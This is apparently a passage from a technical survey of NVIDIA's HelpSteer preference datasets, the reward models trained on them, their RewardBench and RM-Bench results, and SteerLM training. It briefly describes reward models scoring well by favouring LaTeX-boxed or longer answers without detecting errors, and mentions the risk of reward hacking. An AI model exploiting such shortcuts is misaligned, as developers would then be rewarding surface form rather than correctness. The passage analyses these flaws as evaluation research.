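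The prompts changed most between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer used long business prompts averaging 2,492 characters, while HelpSteer2 used conversational prompts averaging 713 characters, about 29% of which included earlier turns. RewardBench's safety category tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous, and summarising business documents rarely calls for a refusal. This mismatch is probably the main reason for HelpSteer's low scores. Open Assistant had looser quality controls but more conversational prompts, and it scored 13 points higher. The prompts explain less of HelpSteer2's lead over Open Assistant and HH-RLHF, which are also conversational. Better labels and stronger answers probably mattered more there.

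Training settings may account for some of the gaps. The team tried five learning rates for Llama 3 70B and used the same settings for the other datasets, apparently without retuning them. Ahrabian and colleagues showed how much an unsuitable setup can hurt performance. Still, unsuitable settings would have to lower the score by almost 23 points to explain the whole difference between the two HelpSteer releases. Nobody has changed the labels, answers and prompts one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

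### Why 10,000 prompts can be enough

HelpSteer2 excludes code and doesn't focus on mathematics, yet the model trained on it scored 90.7 on reasoning. Wang and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that learning to recognise factually correct answers carries over to reasoning.

Llama 3 probably had much of the ability already. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models on two collections of preference data. In mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat those built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times as large.

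On this view, preference data only has to train a model to use what it already knows about mathematics when it scores an answer, and a few thousand consistent examples may be enough for that. The wrong examples can leave that knowledge unused, which would explain why the same Llama 3 70B scored 54.9 on reasoning after training on HelpSteer.

In NVIDIA's later results, a five-attribute regression model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.4 on RewardBench when the team started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. That was 3.6 points higher than the earlier model built on Llama 3 70B, and slightly above the 340-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain may have come from picking the saved version with the best RewardBench score, whereas the team had previously used validation loss.

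### What RewardBench measured

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models, and its shortcomings became clear as scores rose. One is that GPT-4 supplied some of the "correct" preferences. In October 2024, NVIDIA's best HelpSteer2 model scored 94.1 overall, while a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork AI scored 93.8. On hard chat, however, NVIDIA's model trailed by 85.7 to 91.4. Wang and colleagues split the hard chat results by who had decided the correct answer.

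| Hard chat subset | Source of the correct answer | NVIDIA | Skywork | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

Skywork trained its model partly on OffsetBias, a dataset with GPT-4's judgements, so the model may have learned to predict what GPT-4 would prefer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also describes RewardBench as favouring models trained on GPT-4's preferences, but still uses the benchmark because it is popular.

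In the June 2024 results, five reward models trained with GPT-4-generated data scored between 47.1 and 76.8 on hard chat, below the 80.3 of Llama 3 70B with HelpSteer2, so training on GPT-4's output can't be the whole explanation. Something more specific to Skywork's data, such as the kinds of misleading answers in OffsetBias, may also have helped. Any bias towards GPT-4's judgement would have put HelpSteer2 at a disadvantage, because its labels came from people.

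The mathematics items have a different flaw. Wang and colleagues note that the correct solutions have the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones have it under a heading marked "Answer". A reward model that gives higher rewards to boxed answers can therefore score well without detecting mathematical errors. Some of the 36-point difference in reasoning between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 could also reflect a preference for one format.

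By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, leaving fewer than 150 of its 2,985 tasks to improve on. The top models had also become very similar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or closely related training data. Gains on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with gains on seven newer benchmarks.

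RM-Bench was designed to avoid some of these problems. It pairs a correct answer written by GPT-4o with a version that contains a deliberate error, sometimes a single changed word, so that both answers have the same style. People check the result. Its hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a wrong one that is longer or more heavily formatted.

NVIDIA's 94.1 model got 92.2% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons right but only 48.0% of the hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings have almost no correlation with length, but the model evidently still favoured long or formatted answers. The data may not be the main cause, because a later model, trained from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the HelpSteer2 preferences, scored 64.5% on the hard comparisons.

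RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A new category includes questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. NVIDIA's model, which scored 94.1 on the original, got 76.7, the highest of the eight earlier open reward models in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, so its high score on the original was not just an artefact of that test.

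### RewardBench rank and trained assistants

A reward model is useful mainly if it helps to produce a better assistant. Frick, Li and colleagues tested this with nine popular reward models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The same project produced their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected answer. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

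The table gives the results for five of the reward models, alongside RewardBench scores from the NVIDIA and Skywork papers.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Assistant's Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 92.0 | 1172 (1163–1180) |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 93.8 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
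| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |

Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with less popular assistants. Nemotron-4 340B finished last of the nine, and the assistant trained with it did no better than Llama without this training. The intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that Nemotron made Llama worse. The best reward model, Athene 70B, raised Llama's score to 1216. Four of the researchers had also worked on Athene, though the blind votes limit how much this could have influenced the result.

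One possible reason is that Arena users and HelpSteer annotators like different things. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a project summary by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists how often each reward model agreed with Arena users on hard prompts. Nemotron-4 340B agreed 59.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a trivial baseline that favours longer answers and 66.6% for Athene 70B. But Nemotron-4 340B was better than the length baseline at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (61% against 46%). HelpSteer2's annotators gave little credit for length, so a model trained on their ratings may miss part of what Arena users vote for.

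Malik and colleagues found another possible reason. They used 17 reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, and performance dropped sharply when the assistant and the reward model came from different starting models, even within the Llama family. Nemotron-4 340B is unrelated to Llama 3.1 8B, but this mismatch can't fully explain Frick and colleagues' results. InternLM2 7B also comes from another family, and it raised Llama's score to 1204, while a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B brought no improvement.

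Frick and colleagues tested only one small assistant and one training method, and they note that online reinforcement learning could favour different reward models. NVIDIA's experiments, with other models and methods, produced better assistants. Frick and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against HelpSteer2 but stronger evidence against choosing a reward model by its RewardBench rank.

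Even better benchmarks only partly predict how well a reward model will work in practice. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on picking the best of 16 answers, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. For reinforcement learning, the scores helped identify poor reward models but not rank the good ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants, provided they suited the assistant and the training prompts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result for newer reward models. Among several saved versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge used to train assistants, the most accurate did not produce the strongest assistant.

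### HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang and colleagues responded to the limits of HelpSteer2 by including more varied and difficult tasks in HelpSteer3-Preference. Its 40,476 pairs are divided into four subsets, and specialists judged every subset except the general one.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of prompts | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | 1,734 characters |
| Science, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | WildChat | 1,700 characters |
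| Code, in 14 programming languages | 8,857 | ShareGPT | 2,101 characters |
| Multilingual, in 13 languages | 8,063 | ShareGPT | 1,157 characters |

WildChat is a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that runs until April 2024, a year later than ShareGPT. The prompts, including any earlier conversation, average 2,638 characters, almost four times as long as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Python accounts for 38.2% of the code tasks and Chinese for 30.2% of the multilingual ones. The guidelines also differed by subset, with annotators marking down code that had too few comments and answers in the wrong language.

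The team trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained only on the multilingual subset had the best RM-Bench score, 82.4%, while the one trained on the three English subsets had the best JudgeBench score, 73.7%. The pair counts below include ties.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
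| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| All four subsets | 40,476 | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Preference | About 80,000 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

Training on more data did not reliably produce better reward models. The STEM subset alone did about as well as all four subsets together, though it has only an eighth of the pairs, and the full set did worse than either of the two best combinations. The differences on JudgeBench are less certain, because it has only 350 pairs, which gives a score near 70% a standard error of about 2.5 points.

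The comparison with Skywork-Preference is perhaps the best evidence that small datasets can produce strong reward models, because the starting model was the same and the benchmarks were new. HelpSteer2-Preference beat Skywork-Preference on both benchmarks with about a ninth of the pairs. Skywork-Preference includes HelpSteer2 and several other datasets, so the additional data seems to have hurt more than it helped. However, NVIDIA ran this test itself, using a loss it had designed for its own preference labels.

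Wang and colleagues describe their two best scores as an improvement of about ten points over earlier reward models. On RM-Bench, the gain was 12.3 points over the previous record of 70.1. But a model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference from the same new starting model scored 77.3, so only 5.1 of those points came from the new data. On JudgeBench, the new data also accounts for 5.1 points of the 9.4-point gain.

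### What the subsets taught the models

The multilingual model does better on RM-Bench mainly because style affects its choices less. When the correct and incorrect answers were both short, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 84.7% for the multilingual model and 84.6% for the English model. When the incorrect answer was longer, accuracy fell to 78.3% for the multilingual model and 59.8% for the English model. Headings, lists and bold text also influenced the English model somewhat more.

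This was not always a disadvantage. The English model did better on easy comparisons (92.1% against 86.5%), where the correct answer is also the more elaborate one. RLHF with the English model also produced the better assistant. Users may well value some of the detail and formatting that RM-Bench deliberately treats as distractions.

A model trained only on HelpSteer3's code subset scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding tasks, close to guessing, but 74.0% on general knowledge, the highest of all the conventional models. The coding tasks depend entirely on whether a program works, while HelpSteer3's annotators also considered comments and coding style. Wang and colleagues think this explains the low score and suggest combining the subset with data about correctness. However, JudgeBench has only 42 coding tasks, so each one is worth more than two percentage points.

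### Reward models that write an assessment

The team trained its generative reward models on the same preferences, starting from a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The voting version generates 32 assessments of an answer and averages their scores.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench with voting | JudgeBench | JudgeBench with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four subsets | 82.7 | 84.0 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
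| General, STEM and code | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual | 84.2 | 85.5 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 81.7 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

Combining all the subsets no longer lowered the scores much and gave the best result on JudgeBench. A model that writes out its reasons can perhaps apply different standards to a translation and a program more easily than one that outputs a single number. But the conventional models started from a different language model, so the improvement may not come entirely from the written critiques.

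Training on HelpSteer2-Preference again gave results close to those from the complete HelpSteer3 data, within 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 3.1 on JudgeBench without voting. Although this older dataset has few mathematical tasks, the generative model trained on it got 91.2% of RM-Bench's mathematics right, compared with 84.5% for the best conventional model. Most of this mathematical ability must have come from the starting model and its reasoning.

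Voting across 32 written assessments takes over 3,000 times as much compute as producing a conventional score. Wang and colleagues consider generative reward models better suited to evaluating small samples than to RLHF.

### Twenty-six million pairs

In July 2025, Skywork AI made a strong case for much larger datasets. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, selected 26 million, and used them to train eight reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

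The selection began with eight rounds on a smaller pool, which eventually produced about a million pairs.

1. People check a set of pairs, using search engines and language models where necessary, but make the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled. The team tests it against the human labels.
3. For each test pair, the system retrieves similar pairs that nobody has checked yet. It takes eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer. Otherwise it takes $8(1-p)$, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. A confident 0.9 adds one pair and a hesitant 0.6 adds four.
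4. Several language models label the new pairs, guided by similar examples with human labels, and the next round begins.

The team then filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. They kept a pair only if its original label matched the choice of a reward model trained only on the human-checked data. The label also had to match the choice of either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds.

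| Reward model | Parameters | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (the 94.1 model) | 70 billion | About 7,000, plus ratings | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 70 billion | 8,063 with ties | – | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 70 billion | 32,413 with ties | – | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 26 million | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
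| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 26 million | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

The Llama version clearly beat every conventional HelpSteer model and NVIDIA's generative models with voting. It also takes much less compute to run. An experimental version that also learned from rejected pairs with their labels reversed scored 96.0 on RM-Bench and 83.4 on JudgeBench.

The choice of starting model still mattered with this much data. The Qwen3 version, which has the same size and training pairs as the Llama version, scored ten points lower on RM-Bench. Its results almost equal HelpSteer3's two best scores, so in this case a large dataset brought an 8-billion-parameter model to about the level that 70-billion-parameter models reached with a few thousand or tens of thousands of pairs.

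Some of Skywork's lead may come from overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench reuses prompts from existing tests, and versions of these could be among millions of public pairs. The Llama version led the 94.1 model by 20.6 points on RM-Bench but by 7.4 on RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts. The two benchmarks also test different skills, so the smaller lead doesn't prove overlap. Skywork's model still came first on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' ranking.

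In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on their starting model. In a single-round test, selection by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while selection by people raised it by 2.3.

How annotators worked mattered just as much. In a separate experiment, the starting model averaged 71.0 points. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also had a description of what a good answer to each prompt needed, and to 74.2 when they had the full instructions and tools. This supports NVIDIA's emphasis on detailed guidelines and trained annotators, although NVIDIA did not let its annotators use language models.

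An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the data, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those 290,000 pairs are still about seven times as many as in HelpSteer3-Preference. More data continued to help as long as the team filtered it.

Skywork's selection process began with Skywork-Preference, which includes HelpSteer2, so careful human judgements from a small dataset helped to filter a much larger one.

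### HelpSteer3 in 2026

NVIDIA has since moved to much larger generative reward models, which it trains on HelpSteer3 together with other data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes one trained from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA says it uses generative reward models because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. The model's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA added newly collected human preferences and trained the reward model to follow stated principles.

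Other developers give their judges more than preference data. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a language model with a library of scoring guides, checklists, reference answers and programs that check code. The model chooses what it needs for each prompt and records the evidence for each criterion before it decides. This method outperformed ordinary language-model judges on reward benchmarks and in training. It also addresses the weakness of HelpSteer3's code subset, because the judge can run code to see whether it works.

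## Training assistants with the ratings and reward models

NVIDIA has used HelpSteer to train assistants with SteerLM, where a developer requests answers with high ratings, and with DPO or reinforcement learning. SteerLM did well in NVIDIA's tests in 2023 and early 2024. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain in October 2024, although correcting for length and formatting removes about a third of it.

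### How SteerLM works

RLHF requires developers to generate and score new answers throughout training, which is slow and hard to set up. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method that uses only supervised fine-tuning. It has four steps.

1. Train an attribute predictor on answers that people have rated. It reads a prompt and an answer and predicts the ratings.
2. Use the predictor to label the answers in a collection of dialogues, which can include answers that nobody has rated.
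3. Fine-tune a language model on those dialogues, with the predicted ratings added to each prompt.
4. Have the fine-tuned model write new answers to a request for high ratings, label them with the predictor, and fine-tune again on the answers and the labels they received.

After training, a developer adds the desired ratings to the prompt, and the model writes an answer to match.

Ordinary fine-tuning on both answers about boiling an egg would train the model to imitate the technical answer with the wrong time as faithfully as the short, correct one. SteerLM labels each answer with its ratings, for example "helpfulness 1, correctness 1" for the wrong answer and "helpfulness 4, correctness 4" for the correct one. Requesting a 4 on both scales later makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct one. SteerLM can therefore make use of poor answers in training instead of discarding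 them.

The loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with ratings $a$ is

$$L = -\sum_t \log Q(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $Q$ is the model, $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is the usual fine-tuning loss, except that the model also sees the ratings.

SteerLM is slightly older than HelpSteer. Dong and colleagues first used seven labels from Open Assistant, including quality, humour and toxicity, to train a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 80 questions against those of ChatGPT 3.5. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without the ratings reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total score, and adding the human ratings to the same dialogues raised this to 96.2%.

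Replacing the human ratings with predicted ones added another 4.6 points, even though the predictor was trained on those same ratings. Dong and colleagues explain that some annotators are stricter than others and some make mistakes. The predictor's input doesn't identify the annotator, so it predicts roughly the rating a typical annotator would have given. Labelling further dialogues from outside Open Assistant added 1.0 point, and step 4 added 0.5.

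### The 2023 experiment on Llama 2 70B

For the first HelpSteer release, Wang and colleagues applied SteerLM to Meta's Llama 2 70B. They trained a 13-billion-parameter regression model on the HelpSteer and Open Assistant ratings, used it to label the Open Assistant dialogues, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the labeled dialogues. They left out step 4 because it brought little benefit. They did not fine-tune the assistant on HelpSteer's answers, so the dataset influenced it only through the labels.

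The table compares this assistant with others built on Llama 2 70B. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The version used here measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers among several options.

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean answer length (characters) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
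| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Meta's own chat version | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning on Open Assistant | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 | 1,024 |

The SteerLM model's MT Bench score of 7.54 was the highest at the time for an open model trained without data from a stronger one. SteerLM also used about a fifth of the computing time of RLHF. Long answers may have raised the score, because the team requested a verbosity of 4 and GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour them. But Meta's version wrote even longer answers and scored lower, so length can't be the whole explanation.

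The SteerLM and RLHF assistants learned from different human judgements, so comparing them doesn't show that SteerLM is the better method. When Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model with only the Open Assistant labels, it scored 6.90, below RLHF on HH-RLHF and about the same as DPO on Open Assistant. The HelpSteer labels seem to have mattered at least as much as the method. A fairer test would have trained the RLHF assistant with a HelpSteer reward model too.

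Twelve volunteers, all with a degree in computing or a related field, also ranked answers from three of the assistants without knowing which was which. Three volunteers judged the answers to each of the 80 opening questions from MT Bench. They preferred SteerLM to Meta's version in 57.5% of comparisons and to RLHF in 62.9%. Each figure is based on 240 judgements, which would give a standard error of about 3 points if they were independent. Because three people judged the same answers, the true error is larger, so the lead over Meta's version is only suggestive.

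### Leaving out one attribute at a time

Wang and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning without some of the labels.

| Labels left out | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 1,022 |
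| All five HelpSteer attributes | 6.90 | 0.539 | 825 |
| The Open Assistant attributes | 7.36 | 0.556 | 1,022 |
| All of them (plain fine-tuning) | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |

Removing any attribute lowered the MT Bench score, and removing correctness lowered it the most. The team concludes that an assistant has to be accurate to be helpful. The TruthfulQA score rose 1.4 percentage points when they left out helpfulness, which they take as a sign that training for helpfulness alone may make a model less accurate. A rise that small could be due to chance.

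Other results in the table are harder to explain. Leaving out correctness alone lowered performance almost as much as leaving out all five attributes, although helpfulness ratings overlap heavily with correctness and should have made up for much of the loss. TruthfulQA is supposed to measure correctness, yet its score fell most when the team left out verbosity.

Random variation is a likely reason. Each row seems to come from a single training run, and an MT Bench score averages the marks for only 160 answers. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.16. The loss from removing all five HelpSteer labels is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the five attributes isn't reliable.

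### Adjusting length and reading level

SteerLM also lets a developer change the style of answers without retraining the model. When Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a much weaker effect, moving the average reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

That scale, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, measures only sentence and word length, so it may understate the change. When asked what gravity is, the model discussed planets and tides at low complexity and the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. Those answers seem more than half a school year apart in difficulty.

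The earlier Open Assistant version let users adjust the humour and toxicity of its answers. With humour at its maximum of 9, the model told a joke on request, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of its answers to provocative prompts. The average rose from 0.063 to 0.104 when the toxicity setting was raised from 0 to 9, compared with 0.066 for ChatGPT 3.5. Dong and colleagues see uses for this control in video game dialogue and safety testing. They recognise that malicious users could exploit it, and suggest giving most users access to only some of the attributes.

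Researchers outside NVIDIA had less success with SteerLM. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a SteerLM model trained on dialogue drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from. Its answers had very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned them low probability, which can be a sign of garbled writing. This version used different labels and training answers from NVIDIA's, so SteerLM itself may not be the cause. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which trains models to accept controls like SteerLM's from the start, uses SteerLM-style fine-tuning as a baseline.

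### SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM trains a model on labelled answers but doesn't check that the model's own answers earn the requested ratings. A model asked for a 4 may write an answer that deserves a 3. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues addressed this with SteerLM 2.0, which calculates how probable each answer should be and trains the model towards those probabilities.

The target comes from Bayes' rule:

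$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)} \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x).$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write answer $y$, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the probability that this answer would get the ratings $a$. The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. An answer should be likely if the ordinary model is likely to write it and it is likely to earn the requested ratings.

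The regression reward model predicts a single number for each attribute, such as 3.0 for helpfulness, instead of a probability for each possible rating. Wang and colleagues convert the number with a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the values from 0 to 1. They divide the predicted rating by 4 to get $r$, and set

$$\alpha = 24r, \qquad \beta = 24 - \alpha.$$

A predicted rating of 3 gives $r = 0.75$, so $\alpha = 18$ and $\beta = 6$. The curve has a mean of 0.75, which is 3 on the original scale, and a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points. The team chose the constant 24 to match the spread of the training data. A larger constant would make the curve narrower.

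The probability of each rating is the area under its part of the curve. The table is based on the assumption that each rating covers the values that round to it.

| Predicted rating | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Probability of a 2 | Probability of a 3 | Probability of a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 21 | 3 | 0.2% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| 3.0 | 18 | 6 | 8.6% | 85.5% | 5.9% |
| 2.0 | 12 | 12 | 78.2% | 10.9% | Below 0.1% |

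When the requested rating is 4, an answer with a predicted rating of 3.5 therefore counts almost ten times as much as one with a predicted rating of 3.0.

The next task is to train a model $Q_\theta$ to match the target, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid a,x)\log\frac{P(y \mid a,x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a,x)}.$$

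Estimating this directly would require sample answers from the target distribution, and no existing model produces those. The team instead takes samples from the original SteerLM model, $Q'$, and gives each one an importance weight,

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}.$$

Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for answers that the original model writes more or less often than the target would. Then rescaling the weights for each prompt to add up to 1 gives $w'_i$.

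A baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It uses the ratio $b_i = Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)/Q'(y_i \mid a,x)$, rescaled in the same way to give $b'_i$. The gradient of the loss, which determines each update, is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\sum_i (w'_i - b'_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x).$$

Suppose the original model writes three answers with predicted helpfulness of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.0, and the requested helpfulness is 4. For simplicity, assume that helpfulness is the only attribute and that $P(y_i \mid x)$ equals $Q'(y_i \mid a,x)$ for all three answers. The new model starts as a copy of the original, so each baseline is one third.

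| Predicted helpfulness | Weight $w'_i$ | Baseline $b'_i$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.33 | +0.57 |
| 3.0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The update makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. Without the baseline, it would also make the second answer slightly more likely, even though that answer is much worse than the first by this standard. As training continues, the baselines move towards the weights and the updates shrink, reaching zero when the model's relative probabilities for the three answers match the target.

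Wang and colleagues used ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and ran the procedure twice. They trained for only one combination of ratings, with a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a 2 for complexity and verbosity. SteerLM 2.0 could in principle target any combination, but this experiment tested it only as a way to get generally good answers.

### Three methods on Llama 3 70B

The HelpSteer2 paper compares SteerLM with DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for RLHF. In PPO, a second network called the critic predicts the reward. The algorithm makes the assistant more likely to write answers that earn more reward than predicted, and limits how much each update can change the assistant.

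The team first fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations mostly generated by other language models. All three methods built on this dataset.

- For DPO, they turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into 7,221 pairs, with the more helpful answer as the preferred one. In a second stage, the assistant wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model chose the best and the worst.
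- For PPO, the assistant answered HelpSteer2 prompts, and the weighted sum of predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence served as the reward.
- For SteerLM, the reward model labelled the Daring Anteater answers. SteerLM 2.0 then continued from the resulting model.

| Assistant | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
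| DPO, both stages | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT Bench, DPO did best on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO came first among the three methods on AlpacaEval 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM 2.0 did well on MT Bench because the benchmark's questions have several requirements, and SteerLM 2.0 learns from ten similar answers that may differ in just one of them. They also suggest that DPO improved TruthfulQA scores because HelpSteer2's more helpful answers are usually the more correct ones.

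Most of these differences are too small to need an explanation. The Arena Hard scores have margins of error of more than 2 points in each direction, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores have a standard error of about 1.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO beat plain fine-tuning by 0.3 points, while DPO and SteerLM scored lower than fine-tuning. The MT Bench gains may also be slightly inflated, because the team used it to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

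The model's TruthfulQA score fell after PPO, one of the larger changes. The team suspects this happened because HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice questions, so training on its prompts weakened the model's ability to answer them. If so, the lower score may not mean that the assistant became less truthful in ordinary conversation.

The fine-tuning data made much more difference than the method. The model fine-tuned on Daring Anteater scored 7.96 on MT Bench and 39.6 on Arena Hard, while the one fine-tuned on Open Assistant scored 6.75 and 9.8. SteerLM 2.0 raised the Daring Anteater model's MT Bench score by 0.32 points. Ordinary SteerLM raised the Open Assistant model's score by 0.69, probably because Open Assistant's answers vary more in quality and the labels help the model distinguish better answers from worse ones.

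Wang and colleagues point out that their assistants roughly matched Llama 3 70B Instruct, for which Meta used 10 million examples, with about 1% as much data. But the 1% doesn't include the data used to train an earlier version of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter assistant, which wrote many of the Daring Anteater answers.

### Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, using the reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench. They tried DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no critic.

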